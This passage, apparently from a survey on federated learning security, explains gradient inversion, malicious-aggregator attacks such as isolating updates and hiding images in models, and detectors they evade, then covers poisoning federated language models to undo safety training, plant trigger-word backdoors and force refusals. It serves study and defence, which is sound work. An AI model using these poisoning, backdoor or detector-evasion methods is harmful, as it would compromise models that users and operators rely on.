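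Now suppose the batch also contains a second example, (0, 1, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.1. It adds (0, 0.1, 0.1) to the weight gradient, for a total of (0.8, −0.3, 1.3), and the bias gradients add up to 0.5. Division now gives (1.6, −0.6, 2.6), a mixture of 80% of the first example and 20% of the second that matches neither. In general, as Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No More Guessing*, the aggregator recovers

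$$\sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\partial \ell_j / \partial b}{\sum_k \partial \ell_k / \partial b}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$.

An aggregator can sometimes recover individual examples from a gradient computed on a batch. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when the weighted sum is negative, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that example exactly. If several examples activate it, their contributions are mixed, and newer attacks separate them by using the structure of the whole layer's gradient. Diana and colleagues report that these attacks handle batches of up to 200, but only if the batch contains fewer examples than each input has numbers. A batch of 200 colour photographs of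 32 × 32 pixels meets this condition because each photograph has 3,072 numbers, but a batch of 200 rows from a table with 15 columns does not.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers and have fully connected ones only at the end. Dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient in those final layers recovers the network's internal description of the photograph instead of the photograph. The last layer also reveals the label. With the usual classifier loss, the bias gradient for each class is the probability the model assigns to it, with one subtracted for the correct class. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, the gradients are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the negative value identifies the third class as the label.

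### Searching for an image that gives the same gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked deeper networks by searching for the input. The aggregator starts with a random image $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce on the global model $w_t$, and adjusts both to bring that gradient closer to the one it received, $g$:

$$\min_{x', y'} \lVert \nabla_w \ell(w_t; x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

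In the example with one input, suppose the aggregator already has the right bias gradient. A guess of (0, 0, 0) gives a squared distance of 2.24 between the weight gradients, and a guess of (1, −1, 2) gives 0.32. Only (2, −1, 3) reduces the distance to zero.

When an update is computed from a batch of images, the aggregator has to reconstruct them all together. Their order does not affect the gradient, so eight images have 40,320 equally good arrangements, and the search can move back and forth between them. Zhu and colleagues made the search more stable by adjusting one image at a time.

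Zhu and colleagues recovered images of digits, everyday objects and faces with a mean squared error below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An earlier method based on GANs had errors above 0.2. The attack worked on batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels. However, the networks were untrained, and the researchers had replaced their ReLU functions with smooth ones to make the search for the images easier.

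Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, adapted the search to more realistic networks. They argued that the size of a gradient mainly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction says more about the example. They therefore compared only directions:

$$\min_{x'}\; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_w \ell(w_t; x', y),\, g\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smooth images score better than speckled ones. The aggregator can usually infer the label $y$ first, so the search keeps it fixed.

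The table compares the two objectives on 100 CIFAR-10 images, attacked one at a time. It gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared error falls by a factor of 10.

| Network | Distance between gradients | Direction and smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
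| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older objective was far better on the kind of network Zhu and colleagues had used, but poor on the others. Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed larger photographs from a trained network with 152 layers. The results depended heavily on the picture. A photograph of two fish was clearly recognisable, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. They reported that several images were still recoverable when a participant averaged the gradients of 100.

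Some early attacks succeeded by using information an aggregator would not normally have. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values by their mean and variance across the batch. An attacker who knows these statistics can reject candidate images that do not reproduce them. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that Geiping and colleagues' code gave the attacker the private batch's statistics, which participants do not need to send. It also questioned the assumption that the attacker knows the labels, since one method of inferring them works only when every image in the batch has a different label. According to *CENSOR* (2025), without these two assumptions the attacks work only on low-resolution images.

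### Tests under more realistic conditions

In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well gradient matching works in practice. They compared the ordinary search over pixels with a search over the input of a pre-trained generator. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR exceeded 18 and its LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was below 0.1. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The "most exposed" columns give the chance of recovering the most vulnerable image in the batch, using ten random starts.

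| Images in batch | Pixels: share recovered | Pixels: most exposed | Generator: share recovered | Generator: most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 48.3% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 34.8% | 98.8% | 25.6% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 47.5% | 5.1% | 55% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 8.8% |

In the results for 20 images, the attacks recovered only about one image in 20 but had roughly an even chance of recovering the most vulnerable one. This suggests that average image quality is not an adequate measure of the risk, although Du and colleagues conclude that it is.

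The zeros also seem to contradict Geiping and colleagues' claim about batches of 100. Part of the difference may come from how each group defined success. Geiping and colleagues called images with an average PSNR of only 14 recognisable, and a PSNR that low would fail Du and colleagues' test.

In theory, the aggregator cannot determine the images uniquely once they contain more pixel values than the model has parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so it would take more than 3,000 CIFAR-10 images to reach this limit. In practice, the search for the images fails with far fewer because it gets stuck on wrong answers. *The Federation Strikes Back* points out that secure aggregation in effect combines all the participants' images into one very large batch.

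When a participant takes several local training steps before sending its update, the update is a sum of gradients computed on intermediate models that the aggregator never sees. When a participant trained on the same four CIFAR-10 images in every step, the LPIPS of the images recovered by the pixel search (higher is worse) rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Du and colleagues also divided the data into small batches and told the attacker the batch size, but reconstruction still failed within six steps, and federated averaging can easily involve hundreds.

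The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and in batches of fewer than 30. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the reconstruction error. Part of the bound grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch, so doubling each image's height and width, or quadrupling the number of images, would double that part. The proof assumes that the attack's search cannot get stuck in a local minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

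**Stage of training.** Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds and found that reconstruction worked only early in training. On VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues explain that a trained model produces similar gradients for different examples, which makes the examples harder to tell apart. They are also harder to tell apart when a batch contains several images of the same class. Membership inference works better late in training, so stopping training early helps against it but not against reconstruction.

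Skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, help training but also make it easier for an attacker to reconstruct data. Removing any one skip connection from either of two ResNets made the recovered images worse. The attacker can also choose which part of the gradient to match. On GoogLeNet, matching a single block with 2.27% of the parameters gave an LPIPS (a measure of image difference, where lower means more similar) of 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the whole gradient, because the smaller search was easier.

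**Private details.** A reconstruction can resemble the original without revealing anything sensitive. Du and colleagues recovered the outlines of clocks but not the time they showed, and the backgrounds of pictures but not the numbers or text in them. Such a reconstruction might not expose an account number in a photographed document, but it could still identify someone if the outline of their face were enough.

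Updates can still leak training data when participants fine-tune only a small part of a model. Guo and colleagues reconstructed low-resolution images, including faces, from such updates, but failed with larger photographs from ImageNet. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies the same risk for image models that participants fine-tune with LoRA.

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient matching is the most practical reconstruction attack they studied, because it needs only what the aggregator already has, but that it performs poorly. Wang and Li (2025) say in *Hear No Evil* that researchers were led to study malicious aggregators because gradient matching has trouble with large batches and several local training steps.

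Diana and colleagues describe later attacks that exceed these limits by separating the contributions of individual examples or combining information from several rounds. They report that reconstruction quality drops sharply at about 256 ImageNet images. An aggregator in a federation of hospitals would see updates from the same patients' data in every round, so it could gather more information than these single-round tests allow.

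The participants most at risk are those with very little data who join early. *CENSOR* describes a participant with only one or a few examples, who lacks the other images that would normally obscure each one. Benchmarks that divide the data evenly rarely include such participants, but a new user of a phone app could easily be one.

### Rows in a table

Gradient inversion also works on tables of records, but the attacker has trouble telling whether it has succeeded. A mixture of two photographs is recognizable because it looks like a double exposure, whereas a mixture of two records may look like another real record. For example, if division combines 80% of a 30-year-old's record with 20% of a 50-year-old's, the result is a plausible record of a nonexistent 34-year-old.

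In 2023, Vero and colleagues estimated which reconstructed values were right by repeating the search 10 to 30 times from different starting points. A value that came out much the same each time was more likely to be right, so they accepted the quarter of the values that varied least. Diana and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, leaves gaps in the records and still cannot prove that any value is correct. Their own attack can certify a recovered record, but it requires a malicious aggregator. An honest-but-curious aggregator might still learn something from an uncertain reconstruction, particularly if it could check the record against another database.

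### The cost of noise, compression and larger batches

Participants can make gradient inversion harder by changing the update before they send it. Zhu and colleagues measured how several such changes affected their own attack and the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the gradients | Model accuracy | Images still recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
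| Gaussian noise, scale 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.1% | Yes |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 53.7% | No |

Adding noise or rounding the gradients stopped the attack only when it also badly reduced the model's accuracy. Setting the smallest values in the gradient to zero was more promising. The reconstructed images became unrecognisable once more than about 20% of the values were zero. Other researchers had removed over 99% without losing accuracy by carrying the omitted values over to later rounds. This also saves bandwidth, so the defence may have no downside for the participant.

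Du and colleagues retested these defences against newer attacks, in a federation of 100 participants. The victim held ten images and trained on them in one step, which favoured the attacker. Rounding to two bits stopped the pixel and generator searches on one model and lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. This is much better than Zhu and colleagues' result with eight bits, probably because the newer method rounds up or down at random, so the errors tend to cancel in the average.

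They also tried ROG, an attack designed to work on altered gradients. The table gives the LPIPS of its reconstructions, with each defence at the setting that best balanced privacy and accuracy. Values below 0.1 mean the attack succeeded. Swin is a type of transformer for images.

| Model and data | Rounding | Zeroing small values | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
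| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

Du and colleagues say that even trivial changes to the gradients easily defeat the strongest attacks, but only rounding and noise defeated them in all four tests. They also treated an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, though few operators would accept that much. Clipping is also a poor defence in principle, because shrinking an entire update leaves its direction unchanged, and Geiping and colleagues' objective uses only the direction.

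Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches and more local steps, neither of which requires changing the update. But for a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches mean fewer steps. A participant with 600 examples takes 60 steps per pass in batches of ten, but only six in batches of 100. Putting all 600 in one batch would hide each example among as many others as possible, but taking only one step per round is the slow method that federated averaging replaced. A participant with only ten examples cannot use a batch of 100, though it can still make several passes over its data.

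## Aggregators that alter the model or the protocol

Large batches protect training examples from an honest-but-curious aggregator because the examples' gradients mix, but a malicious aggregator can send out a model that keeps the gradients separate. It can also send different models to different participants, change how it combines their updates, or put a backdoor in the finished model.

### One example per neuron

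In the previous section, a batch contained the inputs (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), and dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gave a mixture of the two. An input that makes a ReLU neuron output zero adds nothing to the mixture. Suppose the aggregator sets the neuron's weights to (1, 1, 1) and its bias to −3. The neuron computes 4 − 3 = 1 for the first input and 2 − 3 = −1 for the second. Only the first input activates the neuron, so the division returns (2, −1, 3) exactly.

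The aggregator does not know the batch in advance, so it has to use many neurons and rely partly on chance. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) adjusted the first layer so that each neuron would ideally respond to a single example. Diana and colleagues report that this approach has limited accuracy, especially when examples have few features.

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) instead makes every neuron measure the same property, such as an image's brightness, with a different threshold for each neuron. Suppose three images have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The first neuron responds to all three images and the second to only the brighter two. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darkest image's contribution, provided that later layers treat the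 two neurons alike. The aggregator needs a rough idea of how brightness varies to space the thresholds well, which it can get from a small set of similar images.

The attack recovers an image exactly if no other image falls between the same two thresholds. With 128 equally likely intervals, each image in a batch of 64 is alone in its interval with probability (127/128)⁶³, or about 61%. Fowl and colleagues tested this by adding a layer with 128 intervals to the front of a ResNet-18. They recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 75.75. The best earlier attack had averaged 12.93 on batches of only eight.

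For much larger batches, the aggregator can use one narrow interval that should contain one image on average. Fowl and colleagues estimate that this would isolate an image in one batch in four. Wang and Li calculate about 37% of batches, which is correct if the images fall into intervals independently. From a batch of 16,384 photographs, Fowl and colleagues recovered a picture of a minibus with a legible licence plate, using a layer that made the network only about 1% larger.

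This attack works the same whether the images come from one participant or many, so secure aggregation does not prevent the aggregator from recovering images. It does hide whose image the aggregator has recovered, unless something in the image, such as a licence plate, identifies the participant.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, so the aggregator has to insert a new layer or make the existing ones pass the image through unchanged. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes only the values of existing parameters and extracts data from arbitrarily large batches. It alters the final classification layer so that examples of one class, or with one feature, dominate the gradient. If only one example dominates, the aggregator can reconstruct it by gradient matching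 as if it were alone in the batch.

### Records that the attacker can verify

VGIA (Diana et al., April 2026) lets the attacker check whether a reconstructed record is real by comparing results from successive rounds. It changes the model's parameters but not its architecture.

Like the brightness attack, VGIA measures one quantity for every record and uses thresholds to divide the records into slices. Here the quantity is a randomly weighted sum of the record's features. In each round, the aggregator divides the occupied slices more finely and redraws the weights of the last layer, which changes how much each record contributes to its slice.

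If a slice contains only the record (1, 3), the aggregator might receive 0.2 times that record in one round, which is (0.2, 0.6), and 0.5 times it in the next, which is (0.5, 1.5). The second number is three times the first in both rounds. If the slice also contains (2, 1), multiplied by 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, the aggregator receives (1.0, 1.0) and then (0.7, 1.6). The changed ratio shows that the slice contains more than one record. Once the aggregator isolates a record, it can also work out the value the model was learning to predict for it, such as a person's income.

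Diana and colleagues tested VGIA on a participant with 2,048 census records from California, who computed one gradient on all of them in each round. VGIA recovered every record within 11 rounds, verified them all by the twelfth, and produced no false reconstructions. CTP, an earlier attack by the same group, needed 20 rounds, even though the attacker knew how close together the most similar records were. After four rounds, CTP had produced almost 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

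The next table shows the results when a participant with 1,024 records took several local steps per round. Each cell gives the number of records that VGIA recovered in 30 rounds, with false reconstructions in brackets.

| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (18) | 803 (47) | 804 (182) |
| 2 | 419 (20) | 647 (57) | 863 (116) |
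| 3 | 324 (29) | 521 (68) | 761 (136) |
| 5 | 259 (27) | 403 (68) | 547 (138) |

VGIA still recovered a quarter of the records after 40 training steps (five passes in batches of 128), whereas gradient matching by an honest-but-curious aggregator failed within six steps in Du and colleagues' tests on images. But the learning rate in the VGIA test was only 0.0001, so the model probably changed little during those 40 steps. The attack also produced false reconstructions, so its verification no longer guarantees that a reconstructed record is correct.

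VGIA requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and an aggregator that knows the range of each feature. The participant must accept the altered parameters and train on the same records for about a dozen rounds. A hospital might do this, but a phone that takes part only once would not. Diana and colleagues leave systematic testing of VGIA against privacy protections to future work.

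### Different models for different participants

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the aggregator can still influence what goes into the sum because it supplies the model from which participants compute their updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) used this influence to isolate one participant's update in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*.

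The aggregator sends its target the real global model and sends everyone else a model whose neurons output zero for any input, so its gradient is always zero. Suppose four hospitals would normally send updates of 3, 5, 2 and 4. If the aggregator targets the second hospital, the sum is 0 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 5, which is the target's update. In federated averaging, the other hospitals' parameters stay the same no matter how many steps they train, and the aggregator subtracts those known parameters from the total.

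The attack works for any number of participants, needs no accomplice and would succeed even if the cryptography were perfect. A public register of keys does not prevent it, because every participant is real. The 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues protects the calculation of the sum from a malicious aggregator, but it does not check how participants computed their inputs. Once the aggregator has isolated an update, it can apply gradient inversion to it and knows whose data it has recovered.

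The other participants could notice that their updates are exactly zero, so in a second version of the attack the aggregator suppresses only perhaps two parameters out of millions in their updates. It alters the target's model so that these two parameters have a nonzero gradient only if the batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. The two corresponding numbers in the sum then show the aggregator whether the target's batch has that property. This allows membership inference against one identified participant while leaving most of every update intact.

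Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend checking that all participants received the same model. Participants could compute a short fingerprint of the model with a cryptographic hash function and exchange it in signed messages that the aggregator cannot alter. They could also derive their secure-aggregation masks from the fingerprint. In the earlier example of masking, participants with updates of 3 and 5 shared a mask of 7, which cancelled in the sum. If they had received different models, their masks would differ and no longer cancel. With masks of 7 and 4, the aggregator would receive 10 and 1, and could not recover the true sum of 8 from the total of 11.

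This check stops the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, but an aggregator can still send everyone the same crafted model, as in the brightness attack. It can also leave the model unchanged from round to round. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack by Lam and colleagues that does this and compares the sums of updates from different groups. If the updates of A and B add up to 8, those of A and C to 9, and those of B and C to 11, then A's update must be 3, B's 5 and C's 6. The attack requires the aggregator to know who took part in each round and participants to train on the same data every time, so random batches would make it much less effective.

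### Hiding images in the global model

An aggregator can also use the global model to store stolen data. Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, published an attack of this kind in July 2026. It assigns each pixel of a private image to one of the model's parameters and makes the targeted participant's software minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$$

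Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$ is the correlation between the pixel values and their assigned parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the attack. Training therefore tends to give brighter pixels higher parameter values. Averaging would blur the image, so the aggregator copies the assigned parameters unchanged from the target's update and averages only the rest. When training ends, the aggregator reads those parameters from the global model, rescales them to the range of pixel values and arranges them as an image.

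In the main test, ten participants trained for 100 rounds, and the aggregator stole one image from each of five. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy stayed between 80.77% and 81.21% at every attack strength. The lowest average error in the recovered pixels was 5.2% of their true values, compared with 25% on MNIST's handwritten digits.

In a larger test, the aggregator stole 50 CIFAR-10 images from each of the ten participants. The 500 images took up about 1.5 million of the model's 11.2 million parameters. When the attack spread the images across the whole model, accuracy was 80.85% and the pixel error was 15.9%. When it put them in one continuous block, accuracy fell to 75.71% and the error rose to 20.1%.

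FedCVESA requires control of the participants' training objective. An aggregator with that control could presumably make the participants' software send it the images directly. The aggregator would also need to see individual updates to copy the assigned parameters, so secure aggregation would block the attack as described. Hiding images in the model might still help an attacker who can obtain the finished model but nothing else from participants, for example because their firewalls allow only model updates through.

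### Backdooring, biasing or withholding the global model

The aggregator writes each global model itself, so it could plant a backdoor without averaging diluting it. It could also do so after the final round, when no further honest training would erase the backdoor.

An aggregator can also bias the model by changing how much each participant counts. In the first section's example of federated averaging, three participants had weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and sent updates of +3.0, −1.0 and +0.5, for an average of +0.3. If the aggregator secretly swapped the first and last weights, the average would be 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 = +1.55. No participant could detect this from its own update. The aggregator could get a similar result by repeatedly selecting the participants whose data it prefers and blaming the others' absence on slow connections.

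The aggregator could also let participants do the training and then withhold the final model, or send one of them an outdated version. Participants could detect the outdated version by comparing fingerprints of their models, but this would not reveal a backdoor that everyone had received.

The taxonomies discussed earlier largely omit these attacks, probably because researchers usually trust the aggregator. There is also likely little to demonstrate, since an aggregator can train a backdoored model in the ordinary way and distribute it. FedCVESA perhaps comes closest to testing such an attack. Its aggregator set about 14% of the parameters without much loss of accuracy, although the targeted participants' training had adapted the rest of the model to those values.

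When a company trains its own keyboard model, the aggregator's power to alter the model adds little risk, because users already rely on the company for the keyboard itself. The risk is greater when participants deploy the model themselves and the aggregator's interests differ from theirs. For example, ten banks might hire a contractor to coordinate training for a fraud detector. The contractor could plant a backdoor that lets accomplices make fraudulent payments through all ten banks. An intruder who took over the server could also plant one.

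Participants can test the model on their own data, which would reveal severe damage but probably not a backdoor. A stronger protection is *verifiable aggregation*, in which participants check that the aggregator has added up the updates correctly. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, this check is meaningless if the aggregator alone applies the sum to the model. Participants have to apply it themselves, which makes the system less scalable than the original design. The aggregator then no longer sends out a new model each round, so it cannot insert a backdoor into one, although it might still supply a bad starting model.

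### What participants can check

In *Hear No Evil* (2025), Wang and Li argue that a malicious aggregator's reconstruction attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. Added layers are the easiest change to notice. Common machine-learning software compares the parameters it receives with the architecture already on the participant's machine, and either reports an error or ignores the extra layer. This check works only if the participant has its own copy of the architecture. Fowl and colleagues instead consider an attacker that is an organisation using someone else's federated learning service and supplying the architecture itself.

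Participants can also look for suspicious parameters. A convolutional filter that passes an image through unchanged has one large value and zeros around it. CTP sets an output bias to 10³⁰, which any check for extreme values would catch. The brightness attack and VGIA both give many neurons in the same layer identical weights. A program that compared every pair of neurons would find these repeated weights even if the aggregator shuffled the neurons and added ordinary ones. Fowl and colleagues say that these two measures would make inspection by hand difficult.

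A third check, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, is computed before the participant sends its update. For each layer, it divides the largest gradient from any one example by the sum of the others. If three examples have gradients of size 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 4, while three equal gradients give 0.5. A ratio above 1 is suspicious. The attack by Wen and colleagues raises it to infinity. Wang and Li found that the brightness attack left it close to zero, because that attack exposes many examples at once and no single example's gradient dominates.

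SEER, which Garov and colleagues published in 2024, evades all of these checks. The aggregator trains the model together with a secret decoder instead of setting parameters by hand, so the parameters and gradients look normal. The decoder extracts one image from the batch, such as the darkest. Garov and colleagues reported that it isolated an image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512.

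Wang and Li argue that SEER would not work in realistic federations. SEER relies on batch normalisation, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch, and many newer networks use other kinds of normalisation. Several local training steps would also overwrite the aggregator's adjustments. They calculate that, without batch normalisation, an attacker could isolate an image in at most about 37% of large batches. That would still be a serious leak, because at that rate per round an attacker would have a 99% chance of isolating at least one image in ten rounds. The argument about local steps is stronger, although it applies to attacks like SEER and not to VGIA, which still recovered some records after 40 steps.

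Wang and Li also propose a detector that runs before normal training. The participant trains the received model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and watches for abrupt changes in the layers that attackers usually alter. The detector measures each change in standard deviations from the values recorded in earlier steps. An unaltered ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000 standard deviations, while the attack by Wen and colleagues reached almost 100 billion. The check took less than a second, though this was on a computer with a powerful graphics card rather than a phone.

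Wang and Li say that the detector covers all known attacks of this kind, but they give detection results only for the attack by Wen and colleagues, which the gradient ratio already catches. They give none for SEER, the attack that most needs a new detector. The scores of honest models also varied widely from round to round, so a subtle attack could go unnoticed.

Even a perfect detector would be of little use if the aggregator also controlled the participants' software. Avent and colleagues describe a training round in which the aggregator sends a training program along with the model. A company that writes both the app and the training program could copy the data directly and remove the detector. Checks on the model are more useful when participants run software that they or an independent developer control, as a group of hospitals might, or when an intruder has taken over the server but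 cannot change the app.

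## Poisoning and backdoors in federated language models

Federations that fine-tune a language model usually do *instruction tuning*, in which participants train it on instructions paired with good answers. A dishonest participant can poison this training much as it would a classifier's, but it can do a wider range of harm because a language model's output is not limited to a fixed list of labels. A poisoned model can insult the user, add a link to a malicious website or refuse to answer. Poisoning can also undo the model's *safety training*, which taught it to refuse harmful requests.

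Free text also makes an attack's success harder to measure. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot". They left out "as an AI" because Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, begins many helpful answers that way.

### Undoing safety training

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai et al., 2024) tests a form of data poisoning in which malicious participants train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Attackers can easily get such examples from public safety research datasets, which include answers marked as unsafe, or generate them with an existing language model.

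The attack needs no trigger, because the model becomes willing to answer harmful requests in general. An operator could discover the damage by testing the model with harmful requests before release, but would have trouble working out who caused it. Attackers teach the model to answer harmful requests in the same direct, detailed way that honest participants teach it to answer ordinary ones. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes the two groups' updates hard to tell apart.

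The attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much as 70%, and six existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues therefore propose repairing the model after aggregation. The aggregator uses a language model to generate harmful and ordinary requests and answer them, with a safety reminder attached to the harmful ones. It then fine-tunes the global model on these requests and answers for a few steps. This recovered up to 69 percentage points and sometimes left the model safer than one trained without attackers.

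The repair does not require the aggregator to inspect individual updates, so it would also work with secure aggregation. However, the operator must know what kind of damage to look for. The generated requests would not contain an attacker's secret trigger, so the repair might leave a backdoor in place.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) proposes a defence that identifies malicious participants during training by probing the parameter changes in their LoRA updates.

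Attackers can also make a model refuse too often. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants train on refusals about a chosen topic until the shared model refuses to discuss it. In the simulation, each participant had 500 examples, 3% of which were for safety training. When 20% of participants were malicious, the model tended to become less helpful and less safe overall, because honest examples and safety examples made up a smaller share of the data.

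### Honest participants with poisoned data

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a federation in which the aggregator and every participant are honest. The attacker is a data supplier who posts poisoned examples online or adds them to crowdsourced collections. Zhao, Hu and Liu say this attack need cost no more than $100.

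The experiments used two kinds of trigger: the ordinary word "Firstly", which a user could type without knowing that it was a trigger, and a set of rare strings ("cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq").

Ten participants with similar data fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer factual questions. They used LoRA with a rank of 4 and made one pass over their data in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the attack success rate when 10% of the data was poisoned and every participant held some of the poisoned data.

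| Questions | Trigger | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | Rare strings | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare strings | 98.1% | 92.8% |

The ordinary word worked about as well as the rare strings. The success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the data poisoned and levelled off near 95% at 6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

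The attack was much weaker when few participants held poisoned data. When 10% of the data held by one of ten participants was poisoned, the success rate was below 1%. With four such participants, the rate exceeded 60%. Poisoned data then made up 4% of the total, yet the attack was not clearly more successful than when it made up 2% and was spread across all participants. Wide distribution therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

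Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the backdoor as a signal that adds up across participants. They estimate its direction $\hat{v}$ by subtracting the average update of the unaffected participants from that of the affected ones and scaling the result to length 1. They then split the global update $\Delta$ into a part along $\hat{v}$, written $\Delta_{\parallel}$, and the remainder, and compare the two:

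$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\parallel} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_{\parallel} \rVert^2}$$

BSNR stands for backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. If the global update is (3, 4) and the backdoor direction is (1, 0), the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

During training, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on triggered inputs and learns little more from them, so the affected participants' updates come to resemble everyone else's. An aggregator could not calculate the ratio, since it does not know who holds poisoned data, but the pattern suggests that filters are most likely to work early in training.

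The results are more favourable to existing defences than the abstract, which calls them "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants held poisoned data, and each reduced ordinary accuracy by one or two points on average. FreqFed converts each participant's weights into frequencies, groups participants by the low frequencies and keeps the largest group. A third defence, FoundationFL, did little even when few participants held poisoned data. All three failed once most participants did.

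*FedDetox* (2026) proposes that participants filter their data before training to remove toxic content they hold unknowingly. The filter must be small because the large models that usually screen text take too much memory and time on a phone. *FedDetox* cites a finding that poisoning 0.5% of the data can undo safety training when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Harmless matrices with a harmful product

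LoRA changes the model only through the product of its two matrices, $B$ and $A$, but the aggregator checks each matrix separately. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP), an attack that exploits this mismatch.

If each matrix is a single number, the pair (2, 2) has a product of 4 and the pair (2, −2) has a product of −4. An aggregator that checks only the absolute value of each number would accept both pairs, even though they change the model in opposite directions.

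The attacker first fine-tunes a copy of the model by itself to give the wrong answers it wants. This produces a target for each matrix. In every round, the attacker then chooses the matrices that would bring the average closest to the target without standing out. If $\Theta_i$ is the attacker's version of either matrix and $\bar\Theta$ is the average the aggregator will compute, the attacker solves

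$$\min_{\Theta_i} \lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar\Theta \mid \Theta_i] - \Theta_{\text{target}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Theta_i - \Theta_i^{\text{prev}} \rVert \le \delta, \;\; \lVert \Theta_i - \mu \rVert \le \gamma$$

Here $\Theta_i^{\text{prev}}$ is what the attacker sent in the previous round and $\mu$ is the average matrix. The limit $\delta$ is the largest change between rounds among the participants, and the limit $\gamma$ is their largest distance from the average. A real attacker would have to estimate both limits. As in *PoisonedFL*, small changes in a consistent direction add up over many rounds.

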